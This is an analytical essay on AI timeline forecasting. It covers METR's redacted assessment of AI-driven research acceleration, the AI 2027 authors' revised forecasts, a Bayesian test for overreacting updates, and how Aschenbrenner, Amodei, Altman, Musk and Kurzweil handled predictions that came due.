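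Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

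The finding has some other support. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress because of AI. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, these judgements all draw on one company's data, so they don't independently confirm the finding.

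### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed

Cotra reasons in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

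Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

With experimental compute on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times.

The third step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore put the necessary uplift at perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had reported about 12 in informal polls.

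### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, where 0.9 is the extra speed on Anthropic's index and 0.8 is the share of that extra speed due to AI. If the figure for all developers is right, the same calculation gives only 1.32.

The team's own forecasts had badly underestimated the acceleration of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. Five days after METR's assessment, the team published new forecasts, warning that they might contain errors, and called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. They used several methods to date the SAR.

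| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model in which AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

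The authors also cited a simple model by Tom Davidson that implied a date in 2027. The methods rely on much the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement gives the forecasts less support than it appears to. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic's employees overestimated their uplift from AI, several of the dates would be too early.

The February 2027 date is also weak because the model behind it gave what happened less than a 4% chance. The model is probably wrong somewhere, and selecting its fastest runs doesn't fix the error. The authors also treated the 1.7 figure as certain, although METR's range was wide. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later, because that meant the speed-up had been growing less steeply.

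By Bayes' rule, evidence that raises a possibility from a 4% chance to 50% must be 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 times as likely if the possibility is true as if it is false. A partly redacted estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 does not seem that strong. But the 4% came from a model, and the authors had always believed that the model might be wrong. They also had other evidence, though they called METR's assessment the biggest single influence.

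They tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure but didn't work out why it had failed. They described the analysis as highly preliminary, with no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations was that the replacement for the original AI 2027 model may have underestimated how much AI speeds up research when its coding falls just short of the Automated Coder's. The original model had overestimated this effect.

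### The change of milestone

The headline milestone had now changed twice, from superhuman coder to Automated Coder and then to SAR. The switch to SAR couldn't have made the forecast look more accurate, because a SAR is harder to reach than the Automated Coder and should arrive later. The switch also suited the new evidence, which was about the pace of research as a whole. The authors also compared forecasts for the SAR itself. In August Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a SAR before 2029, and in November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

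Lifland changed his mind much more. In August he had thought that even the Automated Coder was more likely than not to arrive after 2029. If he gave a SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then to pass 50% he needed evidence nearly six times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), their name for AGI as they now define it, would arrive before 2028. According to the title of the November post, the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "After All". Kokotajlo was roughly returning to an earlier view, since his median for AGI had been 2027 until early 2025. Such an early forecast was new for Lifland, whose median had never been earlier than 2031 until 2026.

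### Objections to the November forecast

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then growing less comfortable with them. One objection is that the assessment is about AI research and doesn't address whether a SAR would soon lead to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI could automate AI research but expect progress in other fields to depend on data that is slow to collect. This objection doesn't affect the SAR forecast, but it is a serious problem for the 35–65% figure.

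Another objection is that AI may not have caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation but not experimental compute. Tadepalli calculated that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra progress. But a company can't keep moving chips from other uses to experiments, so that part of the acceleration may not compound.

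The sharpest disagreement is over how much AI helps researchers. Tadepalli calculated that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should rather lose 98% of them than its best models. When OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

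That comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and it covers OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Even so, 1.3 is far below Cotra's 10. Cotra inferred the uplift from the measured pace of progress, while Tadepalli inferred the pace from researchers' answers. If both sets of data are accurate, either the two companies differ enormously or something other than AI labour explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The redacted evidence might settle this.

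Google's recent success is weaker evidence against the forecast. Tadepalli argued that if AI assistance now determined which company leads, Google couldn't have caught up in public models with less of it. But Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may not have released their best models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too long by both comparisons. This is a strong objection to forecasting from time horizons, which the authors had already begun to move away from. It applies less directly to the November forecast, although METR's estimate was also for well-specified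 tasks, and real research is messier.

Another complaint is that the authors should have moved sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also thought many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months.

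There is some truth in this. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. A month later Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding at 2, which implies a smaller uplift for research as a whole, since coding is only part of research and should benefit more than the rest. If he had given Kwa's argument more weight, he would have moved his forecast further in August and less in November.

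### How much should a probability move?

Tadepalli also called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". This criticism applies less to Kokotajlo and Lifland than to people who only ever shorten their timelines, because both had lengthened theirs in 2025. But because they then shortened them in 2026, they could instead be suspected of overreacting to the latest events.

There is a mathematical test for this. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event probability p today and will give it probability q after the next piece of evidence. If p already reflects everything the forecaster knows, the possible values of q must average out to p. It follows that

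E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. So the expected squared movement in a probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who regularly moves more than this is reacting to noise, and someone who regularly moves less is reacting too little.

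The signpost example from the beginning fits the rule. The forecaster started at 40%, with a 40% chance of rising to 70% and a 60% chance of falling to 20%. The expected squared movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Expected uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.18.

No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the expected total of all the squared movements equals the starting uncertainty, p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25.

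The test requires repeated estimates of the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2028. From 2022 to 2026, the authors mostly gave medians, the dates by which they put the chance of the event at 50%. Medians can't replace these probabilities because they may move later even without any news. The probabilities below are invented, but they roughly follow Kokotajlo's medians and end at the middle of the 35–65% range.

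| Date | Chance of AGI before 2028 | Squared movement | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | – | 0.248 |
| April 2025 | 42% | 0.017 | 0.244 |
| January 2026 | 20% | 0.048 | 0.160 |
| April 2026 | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 |
| August 2026 | 33% | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| November 2026 | 50% | 0.029 | 0.250 |

After nearly two years of revisions, the squared movements in this forecaster's probability add up to about 0.10, but the forecaster is almost exactly as uncertain as at the start. From 50%, the expected squared movement before the question is settled is another 0.25 on average, which would bring the total to about 0.35. The expected total at the start was 0.25, so the path looks like overreaction.

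One path can't prove it, though, because the rule applies only to averages. Imagine a perfect forecaster who starts at 50% and moves up or down by 25 points, with equal chances, until reaching 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0625 to the total. Half of all such paths end after two steps, at 0.125, and a quarter end after four, at 0.25. The remaining quarter take at least six steps and reach 0.375 or more. So even a perfect forecaster would look more erratic than the invented path a quarter of the time.

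The direction of the moves doesn't help much either. A fall followed by a rise suggests overreaction, but three rises in a row suggest that the forecaster kept moving too little, as Mowshowitz thought. With only five moves, either pattern could easily be chance.

Adding Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo's wouldn't double the evidence, since the two men share a model and read the same reports. A fair test would need many forecasters or many unrelated questions, chosen before anyone knew whose forecasts had swung back and forth. The forecast event would also have to stay the same throughout, but since August the authors have been forecasting what happens if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

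## Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Altman on dates that came due

Kokotajlo and Lifland are professional forecasters who publish their updates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have also predicted advanced AI within a few years, but mostly in essays, interviews and company announcements, which few people expect them to update. Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, so both gain when investors and governments believe that such AI is close.

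When a predicted date passes without the milestone, a forecaster can revise openly by stating the old claim, the new one and the reason for the change. The forecaster can also narrow the claim to fit what happened, for example by applying a prediction about a whole industry to only one company, or stay silent and leave the old claim unchanged.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026.

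"Strikingly plausible" isn't a probability, so if 2027 ends without AGI, nobody will be able to calculate how far Aschenbrenner should change his mind.

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic in June 2025, and Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation in March 2026, for which Claude did most of the analysis. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* followed in June 2026. Its author disclosed that AI had probably generated more than 30% of the text, that Claude had helped gather the evidence for each verdict, and that they run a website that keeps the scorecard up to date. The two 2026 evaluations are not independent, because both relied on Claude and the later one draws on the earlier.

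The scorecard lists a prediction as "open" if its deadline has not passed and the evidence is mixed, and as "pending" if it is too early for any evidence. It grades ambiguous passages in the essay by what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken them to mean.

| Prediction | Evidence in June 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on a test of knowledge work | On track |
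| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Delisle's audit roughly supports it | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards trillions of dollars | Ahead of his projections | On track |
| Open-source AI fades and America keeps a lasting lead | Chinese open models three to six months behind | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Strong coding, but no AI shown to do research from start to finish | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Growing involvement, but no project | Open |
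| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | None yet | Pending |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | None yet | Pending |

The table omits Aschenbrenner's revenue claim, although it was about to come due. The scorecard's author left it out to avoid crediting him with a success, but this also kept a likely miss out of the tally. The most generous estimate in March was about $60 billion. By September, Anthropic alone was making about $65 billion a year, according to Todd. If OpenAI had stayed at its spring level of about $25 billion, the two together would have been at $90 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast was probably too early by months rather than years.

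Delisle's check on computing power is less precise than "on track" suggests. Aschenbrenner expected chips and algorithms each to contribute half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), for combined growth of tenfold a year. Delisle found individual models scattered by half an order of magnitude on either side of the trend. At Aschenbrenner's combined rate, that is six months of progress, so the audit can't show whether the forecast is on schedule or six months late.

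The "wrong" verdict is the most disputed. A commenter argued that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage. The scorecard's author defended the grade but admitted that the margin wasn't huge, and had already promised to change the grade to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

The author also committed to grading the prediction of AGI by 2027 as wrong if no system had automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, and asked readers to help define "meaningful" before then. Announcing the test early is good practice, but this test is easier to meet than the prediction itself. An AI that automated a third of research engineering might pass and still be unable to do an AI researcher's job.

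The scorecard grades the predictions Aschenbrenner made in 2024 and cites nothing he has said since, so it doesn't show whether he has admitted a miss or revised a date.

### 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told an interviewer that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said AI might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

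He had given a date and a figure but no probability, and he hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it. He was talking about programming in general, so the natural reading is that he meant the whole industry.

The six months ended in September 2025. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how accurate the prediction had been, and Claude graded it "F". Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are far below the predicted 90%.

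Amodei's claim changed as the deadline passed.

| Date | Claim | Whose code |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 90% within three to six months | No limit stated |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic's |
| October 2025 | The 90% prediction is "absolutely true" | Anthropic's, and that of some companies it works with |
| Later in the same October interview | True "on many teams" | Some of Anthropic's |
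| June 2026 | More than 80% in May | Code merged into Anthropic's production codebase |

The October statements come from an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Benioff asked whether AI was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei then added the qualification about teams. News reports generally carried only the stronger statement.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt investigated the claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting throwaway scripts would bring the figure closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the prediction that way. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was more careful than Amodei that month. He said Claude Code wrote "most code"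 but wouldn't give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

Greenblatt judged the prediction false even when he applied it only to Anthropic, a reading he considered charitable. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and about a 65% chance of coming true within six. He had expected the prediction to fail, and estimated that he had won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, so if Amodei gave failure 35%, Greenblatt would have given it a little over 70%. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Greenblatt about twice as much on this subject. That is a moderate penalty for one missed prediction. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei hadn't admitted the miss.

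Amodei fairly objected that people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, which he had never predicted. But he also defended the prediction with another doubtful number. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports him as saying that teams had become roughly ten times as productive. In survey results that Anthropic published with a new model at about that time, employees estimated a speed-up of 20–40%.

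Amodei's twelve-month date came in March 2026. In January, Cherny had announced that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). On 13 March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction, expecting it to look laughable, but found it plausible that AI was writing 90% or more of new code. The blog still called Amodei's remarks "facile", because much of this code was for software that nobody would otherwise have written.

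In June, Anthropic gave a more careful figure of 80%. This suggests that Amodei's timing was wrong, although The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* presented it as a sign that he had been right. Anthropic would presumably have announced 90% if it had passed that mark, so it had probably still not reached it 14 months after Amodei said it was three to six months away. If so, "absolutely true" was also false in October, unless the share had fallen since then.

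The figure also illustrates the blog's objection. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. If people still write 20% of that, they write 1.6 times as much as before (0.2 × 8). Claude's share was above 80%, so the actual multiple is below 1.6, but AI could write most of a company's code without its programmers writing any less.

Amodei therefore narrowed the prediction by applying roughly the same measure to fewer and fewer people, and each time he presented the smaller claim as if it confirmed the original. Anthropic's June figure was much better because it covered a stated month and kind of code. Greenblatt had asked the company for such a figure eight months earlier.

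### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

A much bigger prediction by Anthropic, about the arrival of "powerful AI", is close to its deadline. Amodei has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some of Anthropic's forecasts of when it will arrive have been more confident than others.

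| Where | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" | It "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | Very little |
| Anthropic's blog post of March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | More likely than not by then |
| The advice to the White House that the post announced | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A real possibility |
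| The same advice | It "will be built during this Administration" | Very likely by January 2029 |

The blog post cites Amodei's essay as the source of its date, although the essay is much more cautious. If early 2027 passed without powerful AI, Anthropic could defend itself with the weaker versions of the prediction. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still expected powerful AI around the published date. The code prediction came due that month, so the miss hadn't led Anthropic to announce a later date.

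In late 2025, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable. Writing for Redwood Research, he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all of three kinds of work:

- AI research and development
- the remote scientific work of any single company or lab, in most fields
- most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance, and his own estimate was about 6%.

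A success would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's view than a failure would be for Greenblatt's. Success would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Greenblatt's (0.50 / 0.06), while failure would be only 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's as on Anthropic's (0.94 / 0.50). Someone who initially trusted both equally would be 89% confident in Anthropic's view after a success, but only 65% confident in Greenblatt's after a failure. Greenblatt wrote that one failure shouldn't count for too much if the forecasters admit it.

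He didn't want to wait until 2027 for an answer. As far as he knew, the only prediction Anthropic or Amodei had made for early 2026 was that AI might be writing essentially all code by about March, and he thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. So he wrote some predictions on Anthropic's behalf. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the AI 2027 scenario. That left 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length.

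| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Where things stood, perhaps, in Anthropic's view |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Much more | All or nearly all research engineering |
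| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the row for March 2026. He relied mainly on METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of the year. AI has progressed faster than that. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours already looked too low in early March.

Whether AI has kept up with the compressed timeline depends on the measure. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, which would put AI on schedule or ahead, but Tadepalli's estimate of 1.3 for OpenAI would put it about a year behind. On task length, AI appears well behind. By September, it should usually have been completing tasks that take many months, but OpenAI reported that month that its agents often needed help with tasks of four to eight hours. That report doesn't cover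 Anthropic, whose best evidence is still redacted.

Greenblatt had also written down how each side should react to different outcomes. If AI was keeping up with the compressed timeline in June 2026, he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later. This second outcome best describes 2026 so far. Few of the forecasters discussed here had said so clearly in advance what would change their minds.

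On his reading, the deadline is still about seven months away. He worried that Anthropic would be late to concede that its prediction was wrong, instead of revising it during 2026, because the company profits from excitement about AI while asking the public to trust its warnings.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called both goals "plausible" but added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before" (OpenAI, 2025, transcript). The next day he wrote on X that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (AI chips) and that the company might "totally fail" (quoted in Kellogg,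 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

At first nobody outside OpenAI could have tested whether it had an intern. Pachocki became more specific in the spring, when he told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), that researchers should be able to give the system tasks "that would take a person a few days". In a podcast interview that spring, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said the company was on track, but he didn't expect a system that year that could act on an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment". An intern would work on specific ideas from people and would need more supervision than a full researcher.

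On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself.

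The definition hadn't changed much at the last minute. Months before the deadline, Pachocki had already mentioned specific tasks, supervision and work lasting a few days, and human interns need direction too. But the company no longer mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and it set no success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten would fit the wording.

Much of the published evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human researcher worked, and the company's median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. A day of agent work on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that produces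 a discovery.

The evidence on success is more useful, but it covers tasks shorter than the few days in the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that the research lead Tejal Patwardhan said at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September that its models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

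OpenAI probably met its goal on time, if "intern" means a helper that needs supervision and sometimes fails. Even Tadepalli's low estimate of the uplift, 1.3, would be a meaningful acceleration. But OpenAI's report doesn't rule out a less favourable verdict, because the company never said what result would count as failure.

Altman described the goal differently once OpenAI had reached it. At the conference he said that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months. In 2025, however, he had called the goal "plausible" and said the company might totally fail to reach it. He left out those caveats after OpenAI succeeded but could have cited them if it had missed, so neither result would have counted against his forecasting record.

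OpenAI was too cautious about another date. In the same livestream, Altman thought it plausible that AI would begin to make "small discoveries" in 2026, with medium or larger ones by 2028. By September 2026, according to Patwardhan, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. That is well ahead of a first few small discoveries, so the company hasn't always expected too much too soon.

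Altman's dates for more general AI haven't come due. In 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a slightly later date for a differently worded milestone. At the livestream he said that "AGI" had become too overloaded to be useful, and that it was better to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means". OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards this. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. "Less supervision" is no easier to test than "intern" was, but OpenAI has more than a year to publish a success rate and invite an outside evaluator.

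### Moving the date, or moving the claim

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has mostly moved the date. In 2024 he said, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this "mostly false". During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". He was right to lower 2025 from "probably" to "may", but he also became certain about 2026, so he can't explain a miss as bad luck the way a forecaster who was 60% sure could. With less than a month of 2026 left, even the AI 2027 forecasters, whose published timelines are now among the shortest, are still forecasting when AI will match top experts.

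Amodei's narrowing of his prediction is harder to notice than a publicly missed date like Musk's, and it can mislead people more than silence does. In the earlier signpost example, a miss should lower a 40% belief to 20%, and a success would have raised it to 70%. A reader who trusts the forecaster and hears nothing stays at 40%, 20 points too high. If that reader instead hears that the prediction came true, because it held for a few teams at one company, they go to 70%, 50 points too high.

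## Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions

A forecaster can rescue a prediction by grading it generously, even without changing its date or its claim. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is a well-documented example because outsiders later graded the same predictions he did. He made them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book that describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

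Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology gets exponentially cheaper and more powerful whatever happens in politics or the economy. He then guesses what people will do with the extra computing power. He thought that by 2009 they would dictate most of their text and speak through telephones that translated for them. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes his predictions that in 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power and people would mainly communicate through virtual reality in their glasses or contact lenses.

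### A score of 86%

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, went through 147 predictions for 2009 one by one.

| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

Kurzweil added the first two rows to get 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported an earlier count that divided the predictions into 108 and put 102 of them, or 94%, in those two rows. The 86% figure spread widely. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes it from Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

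Kurzweil graded predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two. He argued that the book had made predictions by decade, so a short delay shouldn't count as a failure. For example, he had predicted supercomputers capable of 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second), his estimate of the brain's capacity. The IBM machine he cited as already running managed a little over 1 petaflop, and a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". But IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine to start work in 2012. The prediction was off by a factor of almost 20 in speed and about three years in time, and the delay seems the fairer measure for a forecast of when something will happen.

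Kurzweil also complained that critics picked out his failures. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored the rest. The objection is reasonable, and the best answer is to have other people grade all of his predictions.

### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began with a random sample. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he assessed ten of the 63 paragraphs of predictions for 2009. He judged five at least weakly true and four at least weakly false, and couldn't classify the other. He calculated that, if those ten were typical, there was about a 99% chance that Kurzweil's real success rate was below 86%. The probability was still 94% when he counted the two most debatable paragraphs as successes.

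Armstrong then split the chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The nine made 531 assessments in total, with one volunteer grading all 172 statements and another only 10. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering site, made 204 more, but its members could choose which statements to grade.

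Armstrong published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). In 2020 he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 3,078 assessments. Kokotajlo was one of the volunteers, a year before he wrote his own dated scenario. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for the 2020 round.

| Year predicted | Graders | Statements | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
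|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% came from disagreement about what the predictions meant, and lateness explains little of it. In a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told the volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Kurzweil would still have scored 78% if he hadn't counted his 12 late predictions as correct.

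### Reading the same words differently

Kurzweil had written that "Cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays and printers communicated with computers by short-range wireless. He graded this correct, pointing out that he hadn't said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, called it weakly true. A reader called it false, because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones. Armstrong's grade seems about right, because Kurzweil's defence covers the word "disappearing", which describes a trend, but not his statement that the devices used wireless.

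The prediction about dictation left less room for interpretation. Kurzweil had written that people would create "the majority of text" with speech recognition, and that it would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He graded this partially correct, arguing that good dictation had reached mobile phones in late 2009 and was already popular, though he accepted that it did not produce the majority of text. Armstrong marked the prediction false. He had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length, and an official American assessment found the software far less accurate than humans. Kurzweil can claim partial credit only by counting the software's popularity, which he hadn't predicted, or his remark that people would still use keyboards. The book repeats the prediction in its passage on education, and there he marked it as wrong.

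That passage also shows that a score depends on what counts as one prediction. It says that students typically have a light, tablet-like computer, that they use it mainly by voice and with a pencil-like pointer, that most text is spoken, and that learning materials arrive wirelessly. Kurzweil graded these as four predictions, which he marked essentially correct, partially correct, wrong and correct. Armstrong graded the whole paragraph as weakly false. Four independent claims that are each 80% likely have a 41% chance of all being right, so someone who requires whole paragraphs to be right can report a much lower success rate than someone who grades each sentence, even when the forecasts are equally good. One reader who required every part of a paragraph to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10–20% on Armstrong's ten, and said it would be higher if they graded sentence by sentence.

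Splitting predictions into parts can also add easy successes to a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes a failed prediction look half right. The 115 predictions Kurzweil graded as correct include the statement that a satisfactory virtual sense of touch "is not yet available".

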